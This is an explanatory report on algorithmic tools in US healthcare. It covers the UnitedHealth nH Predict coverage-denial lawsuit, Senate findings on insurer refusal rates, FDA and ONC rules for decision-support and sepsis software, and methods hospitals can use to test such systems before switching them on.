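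UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides anything. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) calls nH Predict a "care support tool" that helps staff prepare for a patient's discharge, for example by arranging home care. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists by the company's description, can approve care. When they can't tell whether a patient still qualifies, they refer the case to one of about 122 physicians, called medical directors. The company says that only these physicians deny coverage, and that they judge each case on Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict.

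According to the same document, coordinators also use nH Predict's estimates to help decide when to review whether a stay should continue, although UnitedHealth says the coordinators' own clinical judgement ultimately determines the schedule. UnitedHealth's account and STAT's could therefore both be true. A physician could sign every denial while the algorithm influenced which patients the physician saw and when, and a target would give coordinators a reason to refer a patient as soon as the estimated days ran out.

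Other lawsuits raise the same question of whether a doctor's signature shows that the doctor reviewed the claim. Potter reports that Humana faces a class action on nearly identical facts, and that a complaint against another insurer, Cigna, alleges that its doctors denied claims in batches at about one per second. If that is true, the doctors made the final decisions only formally.

### The 90% figure

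The 90% error rate often attributed to nH Predict comes from the complaint in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, which alleges that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

If 100,000 patients were refused coverage, then on those figures 200 appealed and 180 won. Nobody knows how many of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong. If UnitedHealth was right about all of them, the error rate was under 0.2%, and if they resembled the appealed cases, it was 90%. The true rate is probably below 90%, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but the figure doesn't show how far below. Reversals are also common where nobody has blamed this algorithm. Potter cites 2023 figures for all Medicare Advantage plans, whose patients appealed about 12% of denials and won more than 80% of those appeals.

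*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority's staff on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, provides better numbers on how often UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, refused care. It draws on more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. Insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve care before it begins. UnitedHealthcare refused 1.4% of such requests for skilled nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed them. Over the same period, its refusal rate for all kinds of care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% to 22.7%, while its overall rate rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%.

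The timing fits the accusation but doesn't prove that nH Predict caused the rise. Refusals also rose for rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not use the tool. The plaintiffs had no evidence to contradict this. Something else must therefore have raised refusals at those hospitals, and it may have done so at nursing facilities too. The Senate figures also include patients whom the insurer kept from entering a facility, whereas the lawsuit is about patients whose coverage ended during their stay.

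The evidence on admissions is disputed. A naviHealth presentation from January 2022 described a coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement while the patient was still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the Subcommittee that the document was wrong if it implied that the algorithm made those decisions. The company says in court that medical directors never relied on the tool to refuse admission, and that coordinators have not used it for any part of these reviews since May 2023, the month the Subcommittee opened its inquiry. That wording suggests that coordinators used it for something before then.

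One patient's papers are less damning than they first appear. The tool estimated 16.6 days for someone who entered a nursing facility on 3 June 2019, and the patient's lawyer said naviHealth ended coverage on day 17. Another insurer probably covered this patient, because naviHealth began working for UnitedHealthcare only in July 2019. A single match could also be a coincidence, or a sign that the estimate was good.

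### What the insurers' own tests counted

The Senate documents also describe a model that UnitedHealthcare tested in early 2021, which approved some requests automatically and sent the rest to staff. Its factors included how often the company already denied a service and how much money automatic approval would save. The minutes of an internal committee record that early tests produced "faster handle times" and "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning that staff handled requests faster and denied them more often. The committee tentatively approved the model a month later.

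According to the minutes, reviewers refused more requests because they found evidence against approval that they had missed before. That may be true, but staff may also have looked harder for reasons to refuse once the software had declined to approve a request. Independent doctors could have tested these explanations by judging the same cases without knowing what the software had done, and by also looking for missed evidence in the patients' favour. Managers saw the increase in refusals before they acted and treated it as a sign that the model worked.

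CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, tested a model it had built to "Maximize Approvals". CVS found that the model approved too many requests that CVS thought should be refused, and called these approvals "Mistakes". The rate of these mistakes was ten times as high for care after a hospital stay as for ordinary hospital admissions.

As with the billing codes behind Epic's first sepsis model, the outcome label determined what counted as an error. The software was marked wrong when it approved a request that the company refused, whatever happened to the patient. If some of those refusals were wrong, a model that correctly approved the requests would have scored worse.

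CVS had a strong financial reason to use that label. It calculated that it had saved more than $660 million in 2018 by denying requests for inpatient facilities. In April 2021 it introduced AI to cut spending on nursing facilities, and initially expected to save about $4 million a year. Within seven months it projected that an expanded version would save more than $77 million over three years. According to a 2022 presentation, the company had set aside a plan to reduce prior authorisations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

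In December 2022, UnitedHealthcare staff discussed using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals they would win. The stated aim was to make the right decision early and avoid an appeal. An insurer could use such a model to stop bad denials before they reach patients, or to find patients who would not appeal. The documents do not show that UnitedHealthcare used it to find such patients. A regulator could check by comparing denial rates for patients with similar needs but different predicted chances of appealing.

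In July 2026 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare again about these denials, noting that large insurers now claimed to be making prior authorisation less burdensome.

### Where the nH Predict lawsuit stands

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter's summary of the case, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other plaintiffs sued in November 2023.

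In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law overrode them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the related duty of good faith proceed. UnitedHealthcare had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions, and the plaintiffs say that an algorithm made them instead.

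The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on 9 March by Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins, required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how naviHealth developed and used nH Predict, what savings on post-acute care UnitedHealth expected when it bought naviHealth, and how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. Elkins also ordered records, going back to November 2017, on how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors. UnitedHealthcare began using the tool in July 2019, so those records could show whether the pressure on staff changed when it arrived. But she refused the plaintiffs the tool's data, rules and source code, so the case may never establish how accurate its estimates were.

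She postponed the central question of whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. In Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that members paid too much for insurance that did not include the promised review by clinicians. They could win on that argument even if the algorithm's estimates were accurate, but they could lose if physicians made the decisions, however poor the estimates were.

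On 1 September 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence based on the "filed-rate" doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs had objected that the company raised it more than a year too late. The ruling also gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave them until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent other members and scheduled the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. These dates may have moved, because the September ruling told both sides to propose new ones.

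| System | What the company claimed | Who inside objected | Who paid whom | How the facts came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice Fusion's pain alert | It offered unbiased medical information | Not known | An opioid maker paid Practice Fusion nearly $1 million | Federal investigations, which the company settled in 2020 |
| Babylon's symptom checker | Its advice was "on par" with doctors' | Some of its own doctors, according to press reports | The NHS funded care for GP at Hand patients | The GPs' college and academics examined the published claim |
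| Pieces' summaries | Fewer than 1 severe hallucination per 100,000 | Not known | Hospitals were customers, and health systems backed the company | A Texas investigation, settled in 2024; Pieces denies wrongdoing |
| UnitedHealth's nH Predict | Clinical staff and physicians make coverage decisions | Some employees, according to STAT | The government pays the insurer a fixed sum per member | STAT's reporting, a Senate inquiry and a lawsuit; no court has decided whether the tool denied care |

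## What did the law require of sellers, and what does it require now?

Neither IBM nor Epic had to show a US regulator that its product was safe or that it worked before hospitals could use it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. But the agency left most decision-support software alone, and in 2016 Congress exempted much of it. The status of sepsis alerts stayed unclear until September 2022, when the FDA listed them as devices. Hospitals kept using Epic's model without FDA clearance.

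### The exemption

Watson for Oncology was on sale about two years before the exemption existed. The law already defined a device broadly, as something intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and software that recommends cancer drugs fits that definition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) states that the agency "has long regulated" decision-support software that meets the definition. But in an April 2014 joint report with two other federal agencies, the FDA put most decision support in a group of products it did not intend to focus on. IBM could sell Watson without clearance because the FDA chose not to insist on it.

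The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on 13 December 2016, turned much of that restraint into a legal exemption. Software is not a device if it meets all of these conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record, clinical studies or guidelines.
- It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
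- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the seller does not intend them to rely primarily on the software.

None of these conditions requires the advice to be correct. The Act lets the health secretary withdraw the exemption from software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, after notice and a period for comment. But the secretary needs evidence of danger to do so, and in Watson's case the best evidence was in slide decks that IBM kept confidential.

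No public FDA ruling applies the conditions to Watson for Oncology or to ESM v1. Judged by the agency's 2026 interpretation, they come out roughly like this:

| Condition | Watson for Oncology | ESM v1 |
|---|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | Probably met, because it used written findings and not the scans themselves | Doubtful, because the FDA counts hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings as a pattern |
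| Uses medical information | Doubtful, because it also relied on specialists' own preferences | Met, unless its readings count as a pattern |
| Supports a professional or gives recommendations | Met, with a ranked list of options | Not met, because an alarm is a specific output |
| The professional can review the basis | Probably not met | Not met, because the decision is too urgent |

One of the FDA's examples of exempt software, which closely resembles Watson, uses a database of clinical studies to rank approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient. To qualify for the exemption, the software must show the doctor the full study reports, the strength of each study, the reason for the ranking and the warnings on the drugs' labels. Watson probably did not meet these conditions, because its rankings were not based on the articles it displayed and it gave no reasons for them.

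IBM could have argued that it met the condition, which depends on what the seller *intends*, because it always maintained that the doctor decides. On that argument, it would not matter that the generalists in Mongolia followed the advice almost every time. The exemption assumes a doctor who can check the software, but the hospitals with most to gain from Watson had no doctor who could do that.

Epic released ESM v1 when the FDA had no final guidance on the exemption. Christina Silcox, a digital health researcher at Duke-Margolis, told MedTech Dive that people distinguished between diagnosing sepsis and predicting it, and weren't sure a prediction counted as a device. A 2019 draft was also more lenient than what followed. According to Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device?* (2022), the draft distinguished software that "drives" a doctor's decision from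 software that only "informs" it. Epic could plausibly have argued that a risk score only informs a decision, especially since clinicians could see what had gone into the score.

### What the FDA changed, and what it enforced

The FDA's final guidance of 28 September 2022 ruled out that argument. Software no longer qualified for the exemption if it gave a specific diagnosis or directive, or supported a time-critical decision. One of the FDA's examples of a device was software that detects stroke or sepsis and raises an alarm.

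Its main reason was automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, especially when they have no time to check it. A nurse might act on a wrong alert, or do nothing because no alert came. The second error is a real danger with a model that misses as many cases as ESM v1 did.

Bradley Thompson, a lawyer who advises companies on FDA rules, said in BioWorld's *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software* that the test of urgency appears nowhere in the Act. The statute doesn't mention urgency, but the FDA answers that a doctor who has no time to review the basis for an alert cannot independently review it, which seems a fair reading for a sepsis alarm.

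The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The agency now doesn't intend to enforce the rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It also stopped considering urgency when interpreting the condition on recommendations, and on 29 January it issued a corrected version that removed leftover references to urgency.

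Lawyers disagreed about how much had changed. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, saw a more expansive reading of the exemption and found it unusual that the FDA had not asked for public comment. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concluded that the revision was not a fundamental shift. Almost nothing changed for sepsis alerts. The FDA still considers urgency when deciding whether a doctor can review the advice, and it still lists sepsis alarms as devices.

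Thompson predicted in 2022 that the FDA would apply the guidance to a lot of software already on the market. No public enforcement action against an uncleared sepsis alert has followed, although more than a hundred organisations were using ESM v1 in 2025. When MedTech Dive asked about enforcement, the FDA said that it had discretion over when to act and that guidance consists of recommendations.

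The agency does pursue other software makers. In August 2025 it sent the maker of a health app a warning letter, FDA's *SeniorLife Technologies Inc* (2025), for selling an unapproved device. It may have left sepsis alerts alone because hundreds of hospitals had built their routines around them, and switching them all off could have harmed patients.

### The two authorised sepsis products

By mid-2026 the FDA had authorised two products in its category for sepsis software, neither of them Epic's, according to Innolitics' *Software Device To Aid In The Prediction Or Diagnosis Of Sepsis*. The first, authorised in April 2024, was Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, which calculates one score for a patient whose doctor already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture.

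The second comes from Bayesian Health, led by the Johns Hopkins researcher Suchi Saria. Its software monitors every adult in the emergency department or on the wards, as Epic's does. The FDA cleared it on 30 April 2026, and Bayesian Health (2026) announced the decision on 12 May. The company used the 510(k) route, so it had to show that its software was substantially equivalent to a device already legally on sale, in this case Prenosis's, but not that patients live longer.

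Bayesian tested the software on 7,732 hospital stays at four hospitals. A computer first screened out patients with no sign of infection and organ dysfunction, and doctors then judged the rest without knowing the computer's result. This process gives a much better outcome label than the billing codes used for ESM v1.

The software flagged 185 of the 233 septic stays, a sensitivity of 79.4%, with a plausible range of 74.2% to 84.6%. This missed Bayesian's own target, which was for the whole range to lie above 80%. Meeting it would have required catching about 85% of the 233 cases. The software met the matching target for patients without sepsis, correctly leaving 89.5% of them unflagged. The FDA cleared the product despite the missed target, based on "the totality of device performance".

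That totality included the positive predictive value (PPV). The complete summary, which Innolitics reproduces, reports 1,895 flags, of which 221 were correct. That is a PPV of 11.7%, or between seven and eight false flags for each correct one.

The study also did not establish how early the warnings came. A flag counted as correct if it fell within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis, even if it came after onset. The software's inputs include orders for medication and consultations, so it may partly be detecting a doctor's suspicion, as ESM v1 did. The summary does not include a typical warning time or a separate result for flags raised before doctors acted.

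Company officials nevertheless say the product detects sepsis before clinicians suspect it, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. That claim has to rest on other evidence. In a statement to Healthcare Dive, Saria cited peer-reviewed validation and the software's use in hospitals.

Even so, the review lets any hospital read what Bayesian promised to achieve, what it achieved and how many of its flags were wrong. Buyers of ESM v1 never had that information. The company also has to follow a plan for monitoring the software's performance after sale.

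### Would stricter review be worth it?

Stricter review delays products, and how much a delay harms patients depends on how well the product works. Bayesian's application reached the FDA on 6 March 2025, and the decision took almost 14 months. Opponents of stricter review object to such delays because, if a sepsis alert saves lives, patients will die without it in that time. But delaying a product as weak as ESM v1 does patients little harm and spares staff a lot of checking.

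Updates are a harder problem. Nihon Kohden, which makes patient-monitoring software, shipped an update in October 2022 after deciding that it needed no new clearance. The FDA disagreed and sent a warning letter in June 2026. Innolitics' *Nihon Kohden Digital Health warning letter* (2026) explains that the company had done the required analysis, and that the FDA disputed only one answer in it. A cautious company might respond by leaving a known flaw in place rather than risk having to apply again.

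The problem could be severe for sepsis models, because the better ones need retraining at each hospital. If every locally trained version of ESM v2 needed its own 14-month review, Epic would probably go back to distributing one fixed formula, as it did with ESM v1. The FDA can avoid this by approving a "predetermined change control plan", which lets a company make agreed kinds of changes without applying again. Bayesian's clearance does not include one, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record.

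Other critics object to uncertainty about which software is regulated. Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* argues that this uncertainty discourages innovation. Craven (2025), in *Gottlieb*, reports a related objection from Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, who thought that treating some AI tools built into health records as devices could conflict with what Congress intended.

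They have a point about uncertainty, but exempting more software is only one way to end it. The current arrangement is also unfair to companies that comply. Bayesian went through review and published a result that missed its target, while other vendors kept uncleared alerts in use and published nothing comparable. Saria told MedTech Dive in 2022 that FDA review could slow products down but would help her company, because "noise in the market" was holding back credible ones. She has an obvious interest in a rule that sets her product apart from a free one, but that interest is useful because it gives a vendor a commercial reason to run a test.

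Extra Medicare payments could strengthen a seller's reason to run a trial. Bayesian expected clearance to help it qualify for these payments from October 2026, according to Medical Device Network. IBM had no such incentive to run a trial of Watson.

A review like Bayesian's would very probably have exposed ESM v1's weakness before hospitals adopted it. Epic would have had to test the model against doctors' judgements of who had sepsis, and would have struggled to justify a sensitivity near Michigan's 33%. It is less clear that review would have stopped Watson. The FDA would have had to decide what counts as correct advice, and might have accepted agreement with specialists as the standard.

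### The rule that made vendors disclose

A second federal agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so large vendors can hardly do without it. ONC's HTI-1 rule required certified vendors to disclose how the predictive tools they supplied had been built and tested. The rule took effect in March 2024, and vendors had to comply by 31 December that year.

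Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) counts 31 items that vendors had to make available to users, for tools such as sepsis alerts. They included the tool's developer and funder, intended patients, known risks, training data, validation process and performance. People called these disclosures "model cards". Vendors also had to manage the tools' risks. According to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the purpose was to let users judge whether a tool was fair, valid, effective and safe.

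A hospital could have learned from a model card for ESM v1 that patients were counted as septic based on billing codes. Outside researchers would not have received this information, because the rule required vendors to give it only to users. The rule also set no minimum performance, so a vendor could disclose that its model performed poorly and keep supplying it. The rule probably would not have covered Watson for Oncology, since IBM sold it separately from the health record.

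In December 2025 ONC proposed to abolish the model cards. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* attributes the proposal to the cards' lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The first reason has some merit, because a busy nurse is unlikely to read 31 items about an alert. But the cards were more useful to the people choosing a model, and vendors had been producing them for only a year.

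ONC finalised the new rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. It removed 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, instead of the 34 it had originally planned to remove. ONC kept its plan to drop the AI model cards, which Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, lists among the eliminated requirements. The vendors' trade group, the EHR Association (2026), welcomed several of the changes without mentioning the model cards.

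In early December 2026 the disclosure rule was still in force but was due to end that month. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), published on 28 October, takes effect on 27 December, apart from a few amendments that start on 1 January 2027. Under the timetable in ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*, the change to decision support starts on the new rule's effective date. After that, certification will not require vendors to publish model cards, though they may still do so and hospitals may still ask for them.

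### Who answers for a wrong recommendation?

In the United States, if a doctor had followed Watson's advice and given bevacizumab to a bleeding patient, and the patient had died, the family could have sued the doctor for negligence. A court would have asked whether a competent doctor would have done the same, and the boxed warning on the drug's label would have made it very hard to argue that one would.

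The family could also sue the hospital and IBM. But IBM could reply that a trained doctor had decided whether to follow the software's advice. US courts also have not settled when software counts as a product under the law on defective products. The kind of FDA clearance Bayesian obtained would not generally protect a vendor from such claims.

The contract between vendor and hospital can then shift the cost to the hospital. The hospital may agree to indemnify the vendor, covering its losses if a patient sues, or accept a cap on what it can recover from the vendor, such as the fees it has paid. At Watson's highest price, the fees for 100 patients came to $100,000, a small sum compared with the damages for a death. Such terms do not stop a patient from suing the vendor, but they can mean that the hospital pays in the end. Federal rules restrict clauses that silence customers of certified record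 vendors, but not ordinary clauses that shift costs.

The Cures Act exemption also pushes responsibility towards doctors. Software is exempt from FDA review because a doctor is supposed to check its advice, so a doctor who fails to check it is the obvious person to blame. Alerts expose staff to blame in a similar way. Staff have good reason to be sceptical when most alerts are false, but if a nurse dismisses a correct one, the hospital's records will show the warning.

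*AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reported on 2 November that the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, had proposed in an issue brief that doctors, developers and the organisations that deploy clinical AI should each bear distinct responsibilities for preventing harm. The AMA argued that doctors should not be expected to stand between the software and the patient when they do not control much of how the software is developed and used.

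Matching responsibility to control makes sense, though the AMA has an interest in spreading the blame. With ESM v1, Epic chose the outcome label and the weights, hospitals chose the threshold and who received the alerts, and doctors chose only how to respond. Under the AMA's principle, Epic would be responsible for a misleading accuracy figure, and a hospital would be responsible for turning the model on without testing it. The brief does not bind courts or change contracts, so for now a hospital gets that division of responsibility only if it negotiates for it.

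### Europe and Britain

The European Union has no equivalent of the US exemption for advice that a doctor can review. In 2017 its Court of Justice ruled that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions or excessive doses, a kind of function the FDA exempts. Until May 2021, however, makers of most stand-alone software could declare their own compliance. The Medical Device Regulation now puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in a higher risk class, which requires clinical evidence and an assessment by an independent "notified body". Some older products can stay on sale until the end of 2028 while their makers work to comply. The EU's AI Act adds duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. These were due to apply to such devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay.

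Great Britain still uses device rules based on the older European system. Much decision-support software therefore falls into the lowest risk class, in which the maker declares its own compliance and registers the product with the regulator, the MHRA. Babylon's symptom checker was in that class. The MHRA has planned for years to move more software into higher classes, and since June 2025 makers have faced stricter duties to monitor products and report serious incidents. In England, NHS standards also require the supplier and the hospital each to assess the safety risks of health software and record how they will control them. A supplier can meet these standards without showing that its software improves anyone's health.

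## What test could a hospital run before switching a system on?

US rules place most of their requirements on vendors, so a hospital usually has to find out for itself whether an alert works on its own patients. It can run the software silently and compare the scores with what happened to the patients. At a hospital as busy as Michigan Medicine, about 25 days would have been enough to show that the first version of Epic's sepsis model (ESM v1) fell short of Epic's published accuracy. Software that recommends treatments needs a different test, in which specialists read the recommendations and look for dangerous ones.

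### Testing an alert

The hospital first decides which decision the alert should change. For example, a nurse might examine each flagged patient within half an hour and call a doctor if sepsis looks plausible. The hospital then defines what counts as sepsis in the test. Billing codes made ESM v1 look better than it was, and clinical criteria can miss cases because they often rely on the tests and drugs that doctors ordered. Two doctors who haven't seen the system's scores should therefore also read a sample of charts, including those of patients who never got antibiotics, to look for sepsis that everyone missed.

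The hospital could next run a silent trial. Tuttle and colleagues used 11 weeks of silent scores from the second version, ESM v2, at three Boston-area hospitals, which had 1,049 sepsis cases in that time. They left out another 119 patients whose first score came only when sepsis began. A hospital should count such patients as misses, because the ward would have had no warning. Counting them lowers the model's sensitivity at these three hospitals from 62% to 56%.

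A hospital has to run the silent trial before staff start using the alerts. Wong and colleagues thought the ideal design was to test both Epic versions silently at the same time, but their hospitals already relied on the alerts for patient care.

Once it has the scores, the hospital discards any recorded after a clinician first ordered a culture, antibiotics, fluids or a lactate test. When researchers did this at Michigan, ESM v1 did no better than chance. The hospital should also judge the scores hour by hour, since staff will receive the alerts that way.

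The threshold depends on how many alerts staff can handle. Michigan's threshold of 6 flagged about 22 patients a day. If a nurse needs ten minutes for each, that is almost four hours of work. A hospital that can spare two hours has to raise the threshold until the model flags 12 patients a day, and then check how many septic patients it still catches. If it catches too few to justify two hours of nursing time, the hospital should not use it.

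A vendor's suggested alert threshold can work very differently from one hospital to the next. Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation of ESM v2. At that threshold, the model flagged under 1% of non-septic patients younger than 34 and 32% of those over 69, according to Tuttle and colleagues' figures. A hospital whose patients were all over 69 would get alerts on about 35% of stays, compared with 14% across the three hospitals.

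Then the hospital compares the model with current practice. If it already has an alarm, it runs both on the same patients. It also checks which septic patients were already getting treatment when the model flagged them. At Michigan's rates, a 25-day test would include 200 septic patients and about 550 flagged ones. The model would have flagged 66 of the septic patients, and only about 14 of those 66 would have been waiting too long for antibiotics. At ten minutes per flagged patient, staff would spend more than six hours for each of the 14. Some hospitals might accept that for an illness this deadly. (The 14 is also a rough figure, since chance alone could easily make it 8 or 23.)

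Before anyone sees the results, the hospital should write down what would make it refuse the model. For example, it might refuse if the model is clearly less accurate than the vendor's lowest published figure, or if staff would have to check more than 30 flagged patients to find one whose treatment was late. ESM v1 would have failed both tests at Michigan, where staff would have had to check 38. Without a written rule, a manager who likes the product can keep extending the trial until it has a good month. If a poor model has a 5% chance of passing in any one month, it has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five months.

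After the alerts go live, staff can keep monitoring the number of alerts per day, missing data, and the share of flagged patients who turn out to have sepsis. They also need a rule for switching the model off, for example after a week in which nurses get more alerts than they can handle. To find out whether patients benefit, the hospital could switch on the alerts ward by ward in random order and compare the wards that have them with those still waiting.

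### How many patients the sepsis test needs

Michigan had 38,455 hospital stays over about ten and a half months, roughly 120 a day. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of them, or eight a day, so the hospital would need about 25 days to collect 200 cases. It would have about 2,814 stays without sepsis in the same period.

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for how much an AUROC of *A* is likely to vary by chance. With *n*₁ patients who have the condition and *n*₀ who don't, the standard error is:

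SE = √{[*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*n*₁*n*₀)}

Here *Q*₁ is the chance that two random septic patients both score higher than one random patient without sepsis, and *Q*₂ is the chance that one random septic patient scores higher than two random patients without sepsis. Hanley and McNeil estimate them as *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*).

For an AUROC of 0.63, *Q*₁ is 0.460, *Q*₂ is 0.487 and *A*² is 0.397. With 200 septic patients and 2,814 others, the standard error is 0.022. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.59 to 0.67. Epic's lowest advertised figure, 0.76, is well above that range.

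The calculation assumes that the stays are independent, which isn't quite true if the same patient comes back several times. It also assumes that no two patients have the same score, and the estimates of *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ assume that scores follow a negative exponential distribution. Hanley and McNeil found that this distribution gives slightly cautious results for AUROCs of 0.80 or more, a range that doesn't include 0.63.

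A cruder calculation avoids the assumptions about ties and distributions. The hospital can pair each of the 200 septic patients with a different patient without sepsis and count how often the septic patient scores higher. The standard error of that share is at most √(0.63 × 0.37 / 200), or 0.034. The AUROC averages over all possible pairings, so it can't be less precise than the share from a single pairing. The interval is therefore no wider than 0.56 to 0.70, which still excludes 0.76.

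A hospital with 20 admissions a day and the same sepsis rate would need about five months to collect 200 cases. It could learn something useful sooner:

| Sepsis cases | Days at Michigan | Days at 20 admissions a day | 95% interval by the formula | Widest possible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 38 | 0.54 to 0.72 | 0.50 to 0.76 |
| 100 | 12 | 75 | 0.57 to 0.69 | 0.54 to 0.72 |
| 200 | 25 | 151 | 0.59 to 0.67 | 0.56 to 0.70 |
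| 400 | 50 | 301 | 0.60 to 0.66 | 0.58 to 0.68 |

These intervals apply if the hospital's own estimate is exactly 0.63. The chance that luck would raise the estimate enough to hide the gap is about one in seven with 50 cases and almost zero with 200.

Smaller gaps take much longer to detect. UCHealth measured an AUROC of 0.73 for ESM v1. A hospital that got the same result would need about 370 cases before its interval excluded 0.76. Collecting them would take 46 days at Michigan and more than nine months at the smaller hospital. A gap that small probably shouldn't decide the purchase, and the number of alerts matters more.

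The 25 days cover only data collection. Connecting the software, waiting for the last patients to go home and reading charts would add time. A one-month test also can't show how the model performs during a winter flu season or a pandemic.

### Testing treatment advice

A hospital could test a product like Watson for Oncology on 300 consecutive patients. For each patient, staff would list the treatments the software favoured and the treatment the hospital's doctors chose, all in the same format and without naming the source. Two specialists would separately judge whether each treatment was unsafe for that patient, and a third would settle disagreements. Hiding the source stops reviewers from judging the software more harshly or more leniently than the doctors. Including the doctors' choices gives the hospital a rate of unsafe human decisions to compare with the software's.

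If the reviewers find no unsafe advice in 300 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. A system that gives unsafe advice 1% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting through 300 cases without an error. IBM said its software had supported 14,000 people by September 2017, and a 1% rate would mean unsafe advice for 140 of them. If the reviewers found one unsafe recommendation in the 300 cases, the plausible upper limit would rise to about 1.6%.

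If the software favours one treatment per patient, two specialist reviewers have 1,200 judgements to make in total, which takes 200 hours at ten minutes each. The hospital can use recent records instead of waiting for new patients, provided the reviewers apply the standards in force when the patients were treated.

Consecutive patients may not include the rare combinations that make a normal treatment dangerous. If one patient in 500 has such a combination, there is a 55% chance that none of the 300 does. Reviewers should also take perhaps 50 real cases, add one dangerous fact to each, such as severe bleeding or kidney failure, and see whether the recommendation changes. Watson's bevacizumab error was a failure to account for such a fact. The hospital can't calculate an error rate from these altered cases, but from even one failure doctors can learn what to watch for, and the hospital can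 ask the vendor a specific question.

Even a small review can justify not switching a system on. In Copenhagen, a review of 30 cases found that the system had advised continuing a failing drug. But if all 30 cases had been safe, the true rate of unsafe advice could still have been almost 10%.

### How many hospitals test their models

Nong and colleagues (2025) found that 61% of US hospitals using predictive models reported testing at least some of them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% reported testing at least some for bias. The figures come from a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health.

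*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 82% of hospitals tested their models for accuracy in 2024. Most of the difference from the earlier figure of 61% seems to come from the counting, because the 82% includes hospitals that tested only a few of their models. Counted that way, the 2023 figure was already 80%. The share of hospitals testing all or most of their models for accuracy rose modestly, from 63% to 71%, and the share testing all or most for bias rose from 44% to 57%.

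Another 15% of the hospitals answered "don't know" when asked about accuracy testing in 2024, and only about 3% said they did none. The survey went to chief executives, who were supposed to pass it to the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT. If that person doesn't know whether anyone tested the models, any test results probably aren't guiding many decisions.

These surveys can't show how good the tests were. A hospital that ran a two-month silent trial and one that looked at 40 charts after switching the model on could both answer yes. About half of hospitals didn't respond, and the researchers could adjust for a hospital's size and location but not for how careful it was.

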